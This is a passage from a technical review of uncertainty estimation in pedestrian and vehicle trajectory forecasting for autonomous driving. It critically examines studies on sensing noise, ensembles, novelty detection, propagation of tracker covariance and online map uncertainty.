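Nayak, Eskandarian and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian Trajectory Forecasting Using Deep Ensembles Under Sensing Uncertainty*, built noise into both training and testing. Their forecaster receives the usual eight past positions and predicts the next twelve. The noise enters as follows:

1. A Kalman filter that assumes constant velocity processes each recorded track and outputs an estimate and a covariance for every position. Nayak and colleagues set its measurement noise to between 2% and 20% for training and 5% for the main test.
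2. They draw alternative versions of the track from these distributions. Each draw also follows the motion model, because independent draws would produce jagged paths that no pedestrian would walk.
3. Three networks train on different versions of the tracks, with the covariances as additional input.
4. For every future position, each network outputs two covariances. One describes the uncertainty of the forecast, and the other imitates the covariance that the filter would compute from measurements at that moment.

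On the ETH dataset, an ellipse of one standard deviation around a single network's forecast contained the true position about 45% of the time. Ensembles of three or five networks raised this coverage to about 63%, and their ellipses were similar in size or smaller. Including the sensing noise raised coverage to 80%, which Nayak and colleagues present as an improvement.

But for a two-dimensional normal distribution, that ellipse should contain only $1-e^{-1/2}\approx 39\%$ of the true positions, because the familiar 68% applies to one dimension. By this standard, the single network was closest to correct, and the final system greatly overstated its uncertainty. Overstating uncertainty is safer than understating it, but could make a car needlessly hesitant around pedestrians.

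Part of the excess arises because Nayak and colleagues add the two ellipses as shapes, so radii of 1 m and 0.3 m make 1.3 m, while independent errors would give 1.04 m. If the errors are normally distributed, increasing every ellipse's radii by 27% would raise coverage from 63% to 80%, even if the increase were unrelated to the noise. The training data also changed between the two results, so the separate effect of the sensing covariance is unknown.

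The ensemble's average path was slightly more accurate than Monte Carlo dropout's on all five scenes tested. On ETH, for example, its error was 0.60 m, against 0.70 m for dropout. Coverage on ETH was 80% for the ensemble and 73% for dropout, and on the other four scenes it differed by at most one percentage point.

The published results don't show the forecaster's stated uncertainty at several noise levels, which would be the clearest test of whether it rises with the noise. It probably does, because the forecaster takes the filter's covariance as an input, much as Da Silva Martins's forecaster takes the tracker's uncertainty. The three networks barely disagreed, so the epistemic part of the uncertainty would have been little use for detecting this noise. Nayak and colleagues attribute the lack of disagreement to the similarity of the training and test data.

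They also tested the forecaster on real pedestrians in front of a depth camera. In a calibration test, readings for an object 3 m away averaged 2.9 m and varied by 0.06 m. They treated this as noise of about 4%, but most of the error was a constant offset, which the filter's noise model does not cover. The true path stayed within the total ellipse in four of five recorded walks. In the fifth, it went outside the ellipse during a left turn.

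### Reversed, shuffled and missing histories

Distelzweig and colleagues corrupted the inputs of three vehicle forecasters, LAformer, PGP and LaPred, on nuScenes. They reversed the target vehicle's history, shuffled its order, set half of every vehicle's history to zero or deleted three quarters of the lanes, and also combined these faults. Most of these corruptions are far cruder than the position noise of a working tracker. They compared single forecasters with ensembles of three, which were either separately trained copies of one forecaster, one forecaster with three dropout masks, or one forecaster of each type.

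On the original data, they measured the correlation between total uncertainty and the error of the best of five paths:

| Forecaster | Single | Three dropout masks | Three trained copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| LAformer | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| LaPred | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The mixed ensemble reached 0.38. These are modest values, since even a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only 15% of the variation in error.

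Errors increased under corruption, but the mixed ensemble's errors increased less than the single forecasters' in every comparison. Ensembles of one type also usually did better than single forecasters. As with the segmentation ensembles, copies of one design are probably more likely than different designs to make the same mistakes.

The mixed ensemble's uncertainty rose on corrupted inputs, more clearly in its epistemic part than in its aleatoric part. With one exception, the median epistemic uncertainty on each kind of corrupted input was above the upper quartile on the original data. For those kinds, an alarm set at that quartile would catch at least half of the corrupted inputs but also flag a quarter of the normal ones. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC would be at least 0.68, which is useful but far from reliable.

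The exception was the blanked history, where the median rose only above the original median. This is worrying because blanking resembles a real loss of tracking more than the other three faults do. Perhaps the networks mostly agreed on a forecast from the half that remained, but Distelzweig and colleagues did not test this.

Total uncertainty was higher on average, but its correlation with error fell under most of the corruptions, so it was usually a poorer guide to which forecasts were worst. The mixed ensemble again did better than each individual forecaster, and dropout did better than separately trained copies for two of the three designs. Using more varied networks helped more consistently than choosing a particular way of producing the copies.

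### Scores that flag bad forecasts

Most other tests of forecasting uncertainty use clean tracks and change the scene instead. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, trained an ensemble of five networks at one Chinese intersection and tested it there and at intersections in Bulgaria and the United States. They injected no noise. The networks first classify a road user's manoeuvre as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopping, and then predict a path for each manoeuvre. The AUROC for detecting a wrong manoeuvre was:

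| Score | China | Bulgaria | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest manoeuvre probability | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.793 |
| Total entropy | 0.911 | 0.914 | 0.792 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.903 | 0.915 | 0.793 |
| Epistemic part | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.752 |

The simplest score, the probability of the chosen manoeuvre, was as good as any. At the American intersection all four lost a similar amount of ranking ability.

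The epistemic part of the entropy was the worst at ranking errors but the best at indicating an unfamiliar place. Its average rose from 0.068 in China to 0.100 in Bulgaria and 0.148 in the United States. Average total entropy fell from 0.318 in China to 0.299 in Bulgaria, although the networks made more mistakes in Bulgaria. A monitor using only total entropy would have rated the new Bulgarian intersection as slightly easier than the familiar one.

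Scores based on the manoeuvre worked poorly for errors in the predicted path. Shao and colleagues removed forecasts in the order set by each score and measured how much of the possible improvement this achieved, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. For the error of the best path, the manoeuvre scores achieved about 0.46. The spread of the five networks' positions achieved 0.73, but they computed it for the manoeuvre the road user actually made, which a car would not know in time. A score based on the spread across manoeuvres, which does not need this information, achieved 0.64.

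The forecaster's design mattered even more. On nuScenes, the spread of the output paths scored 0.73 for a single Trajectron++ network but only 0.24 for PGP, and ensembles raised these values slightly, to 0.78 and 0.27. PGP draws random samples and clusters them before it outputs its paths, and Shao and colleagues suggest that these steps weaken the link between the spread and the error. A score that works for one forecaster therefore needs to be tested again before it is used with another.

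### Novel scenes and large errors

How familiar a scene is does not determine how hard it is to forecast, so *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) adds two separate modules to a trained forecaster. A density model gives a score that, like the novelty score of Advani and colleagues, is high when the forecaster's internal features were rare in training. A small error-regression head estimates the forecaster's error from the same features.

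The forecaster had trained on dry weather in Moscow. The test set from the Shifts dataset added rain, snow and other cities. To score error ranking, Wiederer and colleagues removed the most uncertain forecasts step by step and measured the area under the curve of the remaining error:

| Score | AUROC for novel scenes | Remaining error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Density model | 56.8% | 0.440 |
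| Error-regression head | 52.3% | 0.232 |
| Spread of the forecast distribution | 50.3% | 0.244 |
| Random order | 50% | 0.536 |
| Perfect order | 100% | 0.190 |

The density model was the best of the methods tested at detecting novel scenes, but it was still close to chance. The error-regression head ranked errors best, though only slightly better than the forecaster's predicted spread. It ranked them about as well in novel scenes as in familiar ones, with a remaining error of 44% and 43%, respectively, of the value for a random ranking. However, the shift to novel scenes was mild, raising the average forecast error by only about 20%.

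Wiederer and colleagues did not add noise to the tracks. Snow may well have made some tracks noisier, but the results do not separate this from changes in how people drive. Like a predicted variance, an error-regression head trained on clean tracks does not account for new kinds of noise. *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) likewise adds a module that estimates the forecaster's performance while the car is driving.

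*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) considerably improved the detection of novel scenes. It trains an extra decoder to predict the second half of a road user's history from the first half. The car already has the second half, so it can compute the decoder's loss immediately. The novelty score is the size of this loss's gradient, which measures how strongly the decoder's internal values would have to change to fit the actual second half. On Shifts, the score reached an AUROC of 71.0%, while the loss itself was near chance at 51%, possibly because the gradient gives more weight to confident errors. For a normal distribution, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean is the error divided by the variance, so halving the predicted standard deviation makes it four times as large for the same error.

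The method looks promising for noisy histories, since a jump in position would make the second half harder to predict. But De Vita and colleagues tested it on new cities, weather and manoeuvres, without injected noise.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead compares past forecasts with what then happened. It accumulates the errors over time and adapts its alarm threshold to whether the traffic is easy or hard to forecast. Adapting the threshold can prevent false alarms at busy junctions, but it could also hide a fault if the monitor classified a lasting increase in tracking noise as difficult traffic.

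### Dropout and ensembles on clean tracks

Two further comparisons of dropout and ensembles also used no injected noise. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, found that dropout made forecasts less accurate at most intersections. At the Chinese intersection, the average error was about 0.40 m for single networks, 0.48 m with dropout and 0.39 m for an ensemble of five. The ensemble's uncertainty was also a better guide to its errors. But dropout in this test switched off half of the affected units, which is a lot for a network that has to output precise positions.

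Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, used milder dropout, between 15% and 20%, and found a smaller difference. Their forecaster predicts a distribution for a car's acceleration and rate of turning. It then draws samples and calculates the path that each would produce, so uncertainty about the motion becomes uncertainty about the position. On highD, a set of German motorway tracks filmed by drone, the results over five seconds were:

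| Measure | Dropout, 20 passes | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the mean path | 0.54 m | 0.44 m |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of uncertainty with error | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Coverage of the 95% region | 67% | 62% |
| Coverage after correction | 95.7% | 95.4% |

The ensemble was more accurate, but neither method was clearly better at identifying the worst forecasts. The stated 95% regions missed about a third of the true positions, even on clean tracks from the same dataset. Chugh and Dorn also say that coverage near the 95% level was close to the stated level, which does not fit these figures, so the shortfall may be overstated. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) reports similar problems in other forecasters, finding that training on negative log-likelihood tends to produce overconfident or underconfident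 forecasts.

Variety among the networks helped here too. When Chugh and Dorn used only the disagreement among members as the uncertainty, the 95% region from five networks of the same design covered 25% of the true positions. Small differences in design raised coverage to 42%, although some of those networks were also larger, which may explain part of the gain.

The correction in the last row of the table is *conformal prediction*, which scales the regions using errors on held-out data. For each future time step, Chugh and Dorn divide each error by the predicted uncertainty in its direction and use the 652nd smallest result from 685 calibration scenes as the scaling factor. About 95% of new errors will fall inside the scaled region if the new scenes resemble the calibration scenes. Noisy tracks would break this condition. If noise doubled the errors of a correctly scaled Gaussian forecast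 and the predicted covariance stayed the same, the 95% region would contain only 53% of the errors.

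## Forecasters that receive the uncertainty of tracked objects and maps

A forecaster can output higher uncertainty for a noisy track only if its input indicates the noise. Many trackers compute a covariance for each position, but most forecasters use only the most likely position. In *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) passed the covariance to the forecaster and changed the training loss so that the forecaster would use it. Later work has done something similar for the maps that some cars build from their own sensor data while driving.

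### How the covariance enters the forecast

Ivanovic and colleagues extended Trajectron++, a forecaster from 2020. Their version works as follows:

1. A recurrent network reads each road user's past states, with the tracker's covariance attached to each state.
2. Another network summarises the influence of nearby road users.
3. A hidden variable with 25 possible values represents broad kinds of behaviour.
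4. For each value, the forecaster outputs a normal distribution over the road user's controls, such as acceleration and steering rate. A motion model converts these into positions, so the forecast is a mixture of normal distributions.

Trajectron++ learns mainly by maximising the log-likelihood of the true future. The new loss also includes the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. It compares the forecast with a normal distribution that has its centre at the true future position $y$ and takes its covariance from the tracker. In one dimension, if the forecast has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the tracker's standard deviation is $s$, the distance is

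$$D_B=\frac{(\mu-y)^2}{4(\sigma^2+s^2)}+\frac12\log\frac{\sigma^2+s^2}{2\sigma s}.$$

Suppose the forecast's mean is exactly at the true position and $s$ is 0.5 m. The distance is 0 if $\sigma$ is also 0.5 m, and 0.48 if $\sigma$ is either 0.1 m or 2.5 m. The distance is therefore the same for a forecast that is five times too narrow as for one that is five times too wide.

However, the tracker's covariance is an odd target for a forecast because it describes only the error in measuring a position. It leaves out the uncertainty about whether the road user will brake or turn, which usually matters more three seconds ahead, so the network has to learn this from the likelihood term. Using the covariance as a target also assumes that it is realistic, and Rabiee and Biswas warned that covariances derived from a mathematical model are often too small.

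### Does likelihood training reward overconfidence?

Ivanovic and colleagues argue that giving the forecaster the tracker's covariance as an input is not enough, because training on likelihood encourages overconfidence. The likelihood is highest when the forecast is an infinitely narrow distribution centered on the true position, so training does not reward the network for carrying the tracker's uncertainty into its forecast.

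This is correct for a single outcome that the network already knows. But a network has to make its forecast before it sees the outcome, and many different futures can follow from similar histories. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 m:

| Stated standard deviation | NLL if the outcome is exactly at the mean | Mean NLL over all outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | −1.38 | 48.62 |
| 0.5 m | 0.23 | 2.23 |
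| 1 m | 0.92 | 1.42 |
| 2 m | 1.61 | 1.74 |

The narrowest forecast scores best when it is exactly right, but by far the worst on average. The expected NLL is lowest when the forecast matches the true distribution, so the loss alone does not reward overconfidence. The overconfidence of Trajectron++ must therefore have another cause, and there are several candidates.

A large network can overfit by partly memorising the future positions in its training set. If its errors there have a standard deviation of 0.3 m in each direction, 0.3 m is also the best standard deviation for it to predict on that set. If the errors on new data are 1 m, the predicted three-sigma region, which should contain 99% of the true positions, will contain only 33%.

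The same shortfall occurs if the training tracks have smaller errors than the tracks the car produces on the road. It can also occur if the past and future positions in training come from the same tracker. A constant offset of half a metre, for example, would appear in both, so the network would never learn that it is an error.

In Trajectron++, all the uncertainty about future positions comes from the predicted controls, and the motion model treats the tracked starting position as exact. To cover a 0.5 m error in the starting position when forecasting one second ahead, the network would have to output an acceleration uncertainty of about 1 m/s². If that lasted, it would grow to a position uncertainty of 4.5 m after three seconds. A Kalman filter avoids this problem by including the covariance of the starting state in its prediction. The same step could be tried in Trajectron++ without changing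 the loss.

The covariance might also have little effect as an input because of how it is computed. In several of their experiments, Ivanovic and colleagues simulated a tracker by running a Kalman filter on labelled positions. A standard Kalman filter computes its covariance from its noise settings and the timing of the measurements, without using the measured values. All pedestrians tracked for the same time therefore have the same covariance, and the network cannot learn from it which tracks are less accurate. For vehicles, they used an extended Kalman filter, whose covariance also depends on the vehicle's motion but still doesn't measure how wrong a particular track is.

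The published tables compare the original Trajectron++, a version trained only on the Bhattacharyya distance, and the full method. They don't include a version with the covariance as an input and the ordinary loss, so they don't show whether that input alone is enough.

The added term does not fully remove the reward for a spike either, because as $\sigma$ shrinks around a known outcome, the log-likelihood term improves twice as fast as the distance gets worse. For an uncertain outcome, a short one-dimensional calculation shows that the best Gaussian forecast under the combined loss is 1 to 1.41 times as wide as the true distribution, whatever the tracker's covariance. So with unlimited data, the added term could widen a correct forecast only moderately. It had a much larger effect in the experiments, which suggests that it mainly keeps the network from overfitting.

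### Results with simulated and real tracking

Ivanovic and colleagues first tested their forecaster on simulated charged particles, training it only on large covariances. When they gave it small ones, its forecasts narrowed, so the network did use the new input. On real pedestrian tracks from ETH and UCY, the two-sigma region should contain 86% of the true positions. After 4.8 seconds, it contained about 27% for Trajectron++ and 68% for their forecaster, while the final error was nearly the same, at 1.13 m and 1.16 m.

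For vehicles, they used nuScenes in two ways. In the simulated version, the filter ran on labelled positions. In the realistic version, the tracks came from lidar data through the CenterPoint detector and the AB3DMOT tracker, and the forecasts were scored against the labelled future positions. The paper gives coverage as a difference from the ideal value, which converts to the following percentages:

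| Tracks | Forecaster | Within one sigma, 1 s | Within three sigma, 1 s | Within three sigma, 3 s | Final error, 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Trajectron++ | 20% | 46% | 53% | 2.34 m |
| Simulated | Distance term only | 84% | 100% | 99% | 2.28 m |
| Simulated | Full method | 36% | 52% | 62% | 2.12 m |
| Real | Trajectron++ | 4% | 18% | 21% | 3.66 m |
| Real | Distance term only | 75% | 100% | 95% | 3.13 m |
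| Real | Full method | 35% | 61% | 67% | 3.09 m |
| Ideal normal forecast | | 39% | 99% | 99% | |

Real tracking made Trajectron++ much more overconfident. At one second, only about 18% of the true positions fell within its three-sigma region, where about 99% should. The new method raised this to 61%, still far below 99%. It also reduced the final error at three seconds from 3.66 m to 3.09 m. Most of this gain does not depend on the likelihood term, since the version trained only on the distance reached 3.13 m.

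The full method's one-sigma coverage of 35% is close to the ideal 39%, so its ellipses are about the right size for typical errors. The low three-sigma coverage must come from a minority of very large errors. Enlarging every ellipse would cover more of these errors but overstate the uncertainty in ordinary cases. Some of them might occur when the tracker loses a vehicle or confuses it with another, because a covariance around one position does not describe the possibility that the track belongs to another car.

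These percentages may exaggerate the overconfidence of Trajectron++, because the ideal values apply to a single normal distribution and the forecast is a mixture. Ivanovic and colleagues observed that for pedestrians, Trajectron++ often output several narrow distributions of similar probability, and its uncertainty appeared to lie in which of them was right. If the coverage calculation used only one of these distributions, it would miss part of the forecast's uncertainty.

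Ivanovic and colleagues expected that propagating uncertainty correctly would worsen the negative log-likelihood (NLL). With simulated tracking it did, from −1.57 to −1.36 at two seconds. But with the real detector and tracker, the new method had the best NLL at one and two seconds. At two seconds it scored −0.19, compared with −0.01 for Trajectron++. If the narrowest forecast always had the best NLL, the less confident method could not have scored better. The result fits the explanation that Trajectron++ learned distributions that were too narrow for new, noisy tracks.

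### What has replaced this method

Trajectron++ is no longer a leading forecaster, and newer work gives forecasters the uncertainty of tracks in other ways. Da Silva Martins adapts three more recent pedestrian forecasters by replacing each past position with two coordinates, two standard deviations and a correlation. The covariance also reflects doubt about which detection belongs to the track, and the training noise persists over time. The forecasters output normal distributions and are trained with NLL, without a Bhattacharyya term. Other systems forecast directly from video or detections, which makes them less dependent on a separate tracker.

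Ivanovic and colleagues left out maps to keep their comparison fair, but named map errors as a source of uncertainty to study in future work. Maps have since become more important. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* describes maps made of lines and points as dominant in several driving benchmarks. When the car builds such a map itself, a kerb hidden from its sensors or a misplaced lane line can cause forecasting errors even if every vehicle is tracked perfectly.

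### Uncertainty for each point of a map

An online mapping network converts camera images into a top-down representation and then outputs lines for road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. Each line is a series of points. Gu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, added an uncertainty to every point. For each coordinate $v$, the network outputs a position $\mu$ and a scale $b$, and learns both by minimising

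$$\log(2b)+\frac{|v-\mu|}{b}.$$

This is the negative log-likelihood of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. The best value of $b$ is the average absolute error, so a point that is off by 0.4 m on average should get a scale of 0.4 m. Gu and colleagues also tried normal distributions, but training was less stable and the maps were less accurate.

The forecaster receives each point's position, scales and class probabilities as one list of numbers, which a small network then encodes. The forecaster can so learn to rely less on a boundary hidden behind parked cars. This method preserves the location of the uncertainty, whereas Advani and colleagues used a monitor that gives one risk score for a whole lane map.

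The estimated uncertainty rose behind obstacles and generally with distance, although it stayed nearly constant with distance for StreamMapNet, which uses information from earlier frames. At night, it rose for pedestrian crossings but not for boundaries and dividers, perhaps because street lamps and headlights illuminate the latter better. Rain raised StreamMapNet's uncertainty. These patterns are plausible, but Gu and colleagues left calibration to future work, so it is unclear whether the uncertainty rose as much as the error did.

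They then trained two forecasters, HiVT and DenseTNT, on maps from four networks, with and without the added uncertainty. The forecasters had two seconds of history and predicted six paths over the next three seconds. Each cell of the table gives the value without uncertainty first, then the value with it. A miss is again a minFDE above 2 m.

| Map network | HiVT, minFDE | HiVT, misses | DenseTNT, minFDE | DenseTNT, misses |
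|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 0.84 → 0.79 m | 9.8 → 8.3% | 2.06 → 2.01 m | 35.4 → 35.0% |
| MapTRv2 | 0.85 → 0.81 m | 9.9 → 8.6% | 2.31 → 2.34 m | 41.4 → 39.1% |
| MapTRv2 with lane centrelines | 0.78 → 0.75 m | 8.5 → 7.3% | 1.35 → 1.31 m | 15.2 → 15.9% |
| StreamMapNet | 0.82 → 0.80 m | 9.3 → 8.6% | 1.74 → 1.65 m | 25.7 → 23.6% |

HiVT improved with every map, but only by 2 to 5 cm at the endpoint. DenseTNT's results were mixed, although it needed fewer passes through the training data. With MapTR, for example, it needed four instead of eight.

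More accurate forecasts do not prove that the uncertainty estimates are right. DenseTNT forecast more accurately with predicted centrelines than with the true ones, because the mapping network sometimes drew several lines in one lane, which gave DenseTNT more possible endpoints. MapTRv2 draws considerably better maps than MapTR, but HiVT's forecasts were slightly worse with MapTRv2's maps. These results do not show whether the forecaster's uncertainty rose when the map was poor, which Ivanovic's team had tested for tracks.

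### When map uncertainty helps

In *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied when the forecaster benefits from map uncertainty. They compared how far the car turned in the past two seconds with how far it turned in the next two. In 52% of cases the difference was below 1, apparently in degrees, so the car was going straight or in a steady curve.

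In these steady cases, map uncertainty made HiVT's forecasts slightly worse. The minADE rose from 0.3466 m to 0.3490 m and the minFDE from 0.5980 m to 0.6016 m, differences of a few millimetres that hardly matter in practice. Forecasts improved when the car's motion changed more. If every case counts equally in the overall average, the figures imply that minADE fell by about 5% in the other 48% of cases. This makes sense because past motion is a good guide on a steady course but does not yet reflect a bend the car is about to enter.

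Zhang and colleagues therefore run two forecasters in parallel, one with map uncertainty and one without. A small network takes both forecasts as input and assigns each a weight. The forecast without map uncertainty received an average weight of 0.82 in steady cases and 0.37 otherwise. With MapTRv2, this weighting reduced HiVT's minFDE from 0.805 m to 0.791 m. Some of the gain could come simply from averaging two forecasts, as in an ensemble, and Zhang and colleagues do not test a fixed 50/50 average.

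Their second change is to give each map point a full covariance, including the correlation between its two coordinates. This matters when the map is rotated. Suppose a point on a lane line has a standard deviation of 1 m along the road and 0.1 m across it. After a 45° rotation, the standard deviation is 0.71 m in each coordinate, and the correlation between them is 0.98. The earlier method keeps the two standard deviations but discards the correlation, which turns a long, narrow uncertainty ellipse into a circle. The forecaster then doesn't receive the information that the line's sideways position is accurate.

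In tests with MapTR, the correlation mattered more than the shape of the distribution. HiVT's minFDE was 0.805 m with independent Laplace distributions and 0.808 m with independent normal ones. Adding the correlation reduced these to 0.786 m and 0.781 m.

The paper's largest reported gain is for DenseTNT with lane centrelines, where the miss rate fell by 23.6%, from 20.8% with the earlier uncertainty method to 15.9%. The earlier method had made the forecasts worse, and compared with using no uncertainty, the miss rate fell by only 7.5%, from 17.2%. In the 2024 study, DenseTNT had already reached 15.2% with the same kind of map and no uncertainty, so training settings can evidently matter more than the treatment of uncertainty.

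### Disagreement between two map predictions

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction*, estimate map uncertainty from the disagreement between a main head and an auxiliary head, which together resemble a very small ensemble. The two heads read features from different depths of the image network, and each predicts the position and class of every map element. The forecaster receives the average class probabilities and how much the two heads' predictions differ.

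With HiVT and lane centrelines, minFDE fell from 0.749 m with the earlier method to 0.676 m, and the miss rate fell from 7.3% to 5.7%. The paper also reports a 22% reduction in miss rate with StreamMapNet, but its figures, 8.6% and 8.0%, give only about 8%. DenseTNT again had mixed results, with its miss rate rising from 39.1% to 42.3% when used with MapTRv2.

Tests of the separate parts suggest that uncertainty about an element's class is more useful than uncertainty about its position. With MapTR, adding only the positional disagreement raised DenseTNT's minFDE from 2.01 m to 2.21 m, while adding only the class information lowered it to 1.94 m, and adding both lowered it to 1.91 m. The formula for the positional score may be part of the reason. As printed, the score averages $\mu\log(\mu/\mu')$ for coordinates $\mu$ and $\mu'$, but this expression is designed for probabilities. For coordinates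 of 0.5 and 0.6 it gives −0.09, and with the two heads swapped it gives +0.11, although the disagreement is the same.

Sun and colleagues also show a forecasting error that information about map uncertainty could not have corrected, because the uncertainty lay in the driver's behaviour. A car on a clear, straight road drifted to the left, while the forecast continued straight ahead.

### Errors shared along a line

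The methods so far assume that the errors of points on a line are independent, but a badly aligned camera shifts neighbouring points together. Suppose a lane line has 50 points, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The standard deviation of the line's average position is 0.07 m if the errors are independent, but 0.5 m if all the points share the same error. A forecaster that assumes independence could therefore greatly underestimate the uncertainty in the lane's position.

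Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Matters*, describe the whole line with one covariance,

$$\Sigma=D+\kappa LL^\top.$$

The diagonal matrix $D$ holds the independent errors, and $L$ describes how points move together, such as when the whole line shifts or its curve changes. $\kappa$ starts at zero, so the network first learns independent errors and then gradually adds the shared ones. Predicting every entry of the covariance directly had made training unstable. Using $D$ and $L$ instead takes about a quarter as many numbers for a line with 50 points. The forecaster receives the part of the covariance that belongs to each point.

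The following table gives HiVT's minFDE with the different kinds of map uncertainty:

| Map uncertainty | MapTR | MapTRv2 | MapTRv2 with lane centrelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.842 m | 0.850 m | 0.782 m |
| Independent coordinates (Gu and colleagues) | 0.791 m | 0.813 m | 0.749 m |
| Correlation within each point, with gate (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.740 m | 0.754 m | 0.740 m |
| Disagreement between two heads (Sun and colleagues) | 0.756 m | 0.762 m | 0.676 m |
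| Correlation along the line (Gogoi and colleagues) | 0.710 m | 0.717 m | 0.665 m |

With lane centrelines, the last method comes within 2% of the 0.653 m that HiVT reached with the true map. But the comparison favours this method. Gogoi and colleagues trained their uncertainty-aware mapping networks for 45 passes through the data instead of the usual 24, while the figures without uncertainty match those in the 2024 study. The longer training improved the maps. With MapTR and independent uncertainties, for example, accuracy rose from 45% to 52%.

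They also changed how the forecaster uses each map element's confidence score, which now directly strengthens or weakens the element's features. With MapTR, this change alone reduced minFDE from 0.804 m to 0.768 m, without any correlation between points. The new covariance accounts for at most the further drop to 0.710 m, about 60% of the total gain. As in the two-head study, the forecaster benefited considerably from better information about whether an element exists.

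The forecaster can also receive the mapping network's internal top-down features along with the finished lines. Gogoi and colleagues report that a version of the 2025 method that used these features had a minFDE of 0.702 m with MapTR and 0.693 m with MapTRv2, both lower than their own method's, but a higher minFDE than theirs with centrelines. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Uncertainty-Aware Map Estimation and BEV Features for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, use map uncertainty to balance the features and the lines. They found the largest improvements where the map was poor or road users interacted a lot.

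### Roads the mapping network has not seen

The usual nuScenes split makes online mapping look easier than it is. Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MapLightning*, report a 79.4% overlap between the places in its training and validation data, and instead use a split with a 0.9% overlap. With the usual split, a mapping network can memorize many of the roads it is tested on, which may lower its estimated uncertainty.

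On this split, adding an uncertainty output made the maps much less accurate. Mean average precision fell from 19.0% to 12.2% for MapTR, from 26.7% to 18.0% for MapTRv2 and from 26.1% to 10.9% for StreamMapNet. The paper's own network fell less, from 35.3% to 32.4%. On the original split, the 2024 study had found almost no change for MapTR and MapTRv2, but a drop from 78% to 70% for StreamMapNet.

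Zheng and colleagues suggest that the loss is responsible. In the Laplace loss, the gradient for a predicted coordinate is proportional to $1/b$, where $b$ is the predicted scale, so a point with a scale of 2 m gets a tenth of the correction given to a point with a scale of 0.2 m. The network can therefore predict a large uncertainty for a difficult road edge and then learn little about where the edge is.

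Forecast accuracy varied much less than map accuracy. With uncertainty included, HiVT's minFDE on the new split was 0.952 m with MapTR, 0.958 m with MapTRv2 and 0.914 m with MapLightning, although MapLightning's map accuracy was nearly three times MapTR's. A vehicle's past motion may provide most of what the forecaster needs to predict three seconds ahead. Zheng and colleagues did not train HiVT on maps without uncertainty on this split, so it is unknown whether including uncertainty makes up for the maps' lower accuracy on unfamiliar roads.

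## Training forecasters on realistic tracker errors

Salehi and colleagues made forecasters much more robust by retraining them on noisy tracks, but their noise, unlike a real tracker's errors, did not persist from one time step to the next. In real tracking, it is also often uncertain which detection belongs to which person. Da Silva Martins's team accounted for both problems when training three pedestrian forecasters, SingularTrajectory, MART and VISTA, and tested them on a real tracker's output.

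### How a tracker's doubt becomes a covariance

At each time step, a tracker has to decide which new detection continues a pedestrian's track. It calculates a cost for each candidate, for example from the overlap between bounding boxes, and usually keeps only the best match. Da Silva Martins's team instead converts the costs $c_k$ into weights,

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-c_k}}{\sum_j e^{-c_j}},$$

so two candidates whose costs differ by 0.85 get weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each candidate also has a position $\mu_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma_k$ of its own. The law of total variance combines them all into one position and one covariance:

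$$\mu=\sum_k w_k\mu_k,\qquad \Sigma=\sum_k w_k\Sigma_k+\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top.$$

The first sum in $\Sigma$ is the average uncertainty of the individual detections. The second measures how far apart the candidates are, and it is zero if there is only one candidate.

If two candidates are 1 m apart with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined position is 0.3 m from the first and 0.7 m from the second. The second sum then adds a variance of $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$ m² along the line between them. If each detection has a standard deviation of 0.4 m, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.16+0.21}=0.61$ m along that line and still 0.4 m across it. With candidates 2 m apart, the added variance would be 0.84 m².

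The combined position matches neither candidate, as with the cyclist on one side or the other of a van. If the first candidate is correct, the history is now off by 0.3 m. The forecaster receives only the total covariance, so it cannot distinguish one imprecise detection from two precise ones that could each belong to the same track. The weights also depend on the scale of the costs, so they are not calibrated probabilities.

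The covariance of a single detection is only a rough proxy for its uncertainty. The horizontal and vertical variances in the image are the squared width and height of the bounding box, each divided by the detector's confidence, so even a fully confident detection has standard deviations equal to the box's width and height. The paper describes this covariance as a cue to reliability rather than a calibrated estimate.

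The proxy can hide uncertainty about which detection is right. The method takes the bottom of the box as the pedestrian's position and projects the covariance onto the ground. If a camera looks down at 30°, the height of a 1.7 m person in the image corresponds to about 2.9 m of ground, which gives a variance of about 8.7 m² along the line of sight. Two candidates 1 m apart along that line would add only 0.21 m². The same separation sideways would nearly double the variance, because a box 0.5 m wide gives only 0.25 m².

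Some trackers output only finished tracks, without the costs. The team found it could replace the internal costs of its tracker, BoT-SORT, with simple measures of box overlap. This even improved the NLL for all three forecasters on the Oxford Town Centre videos.

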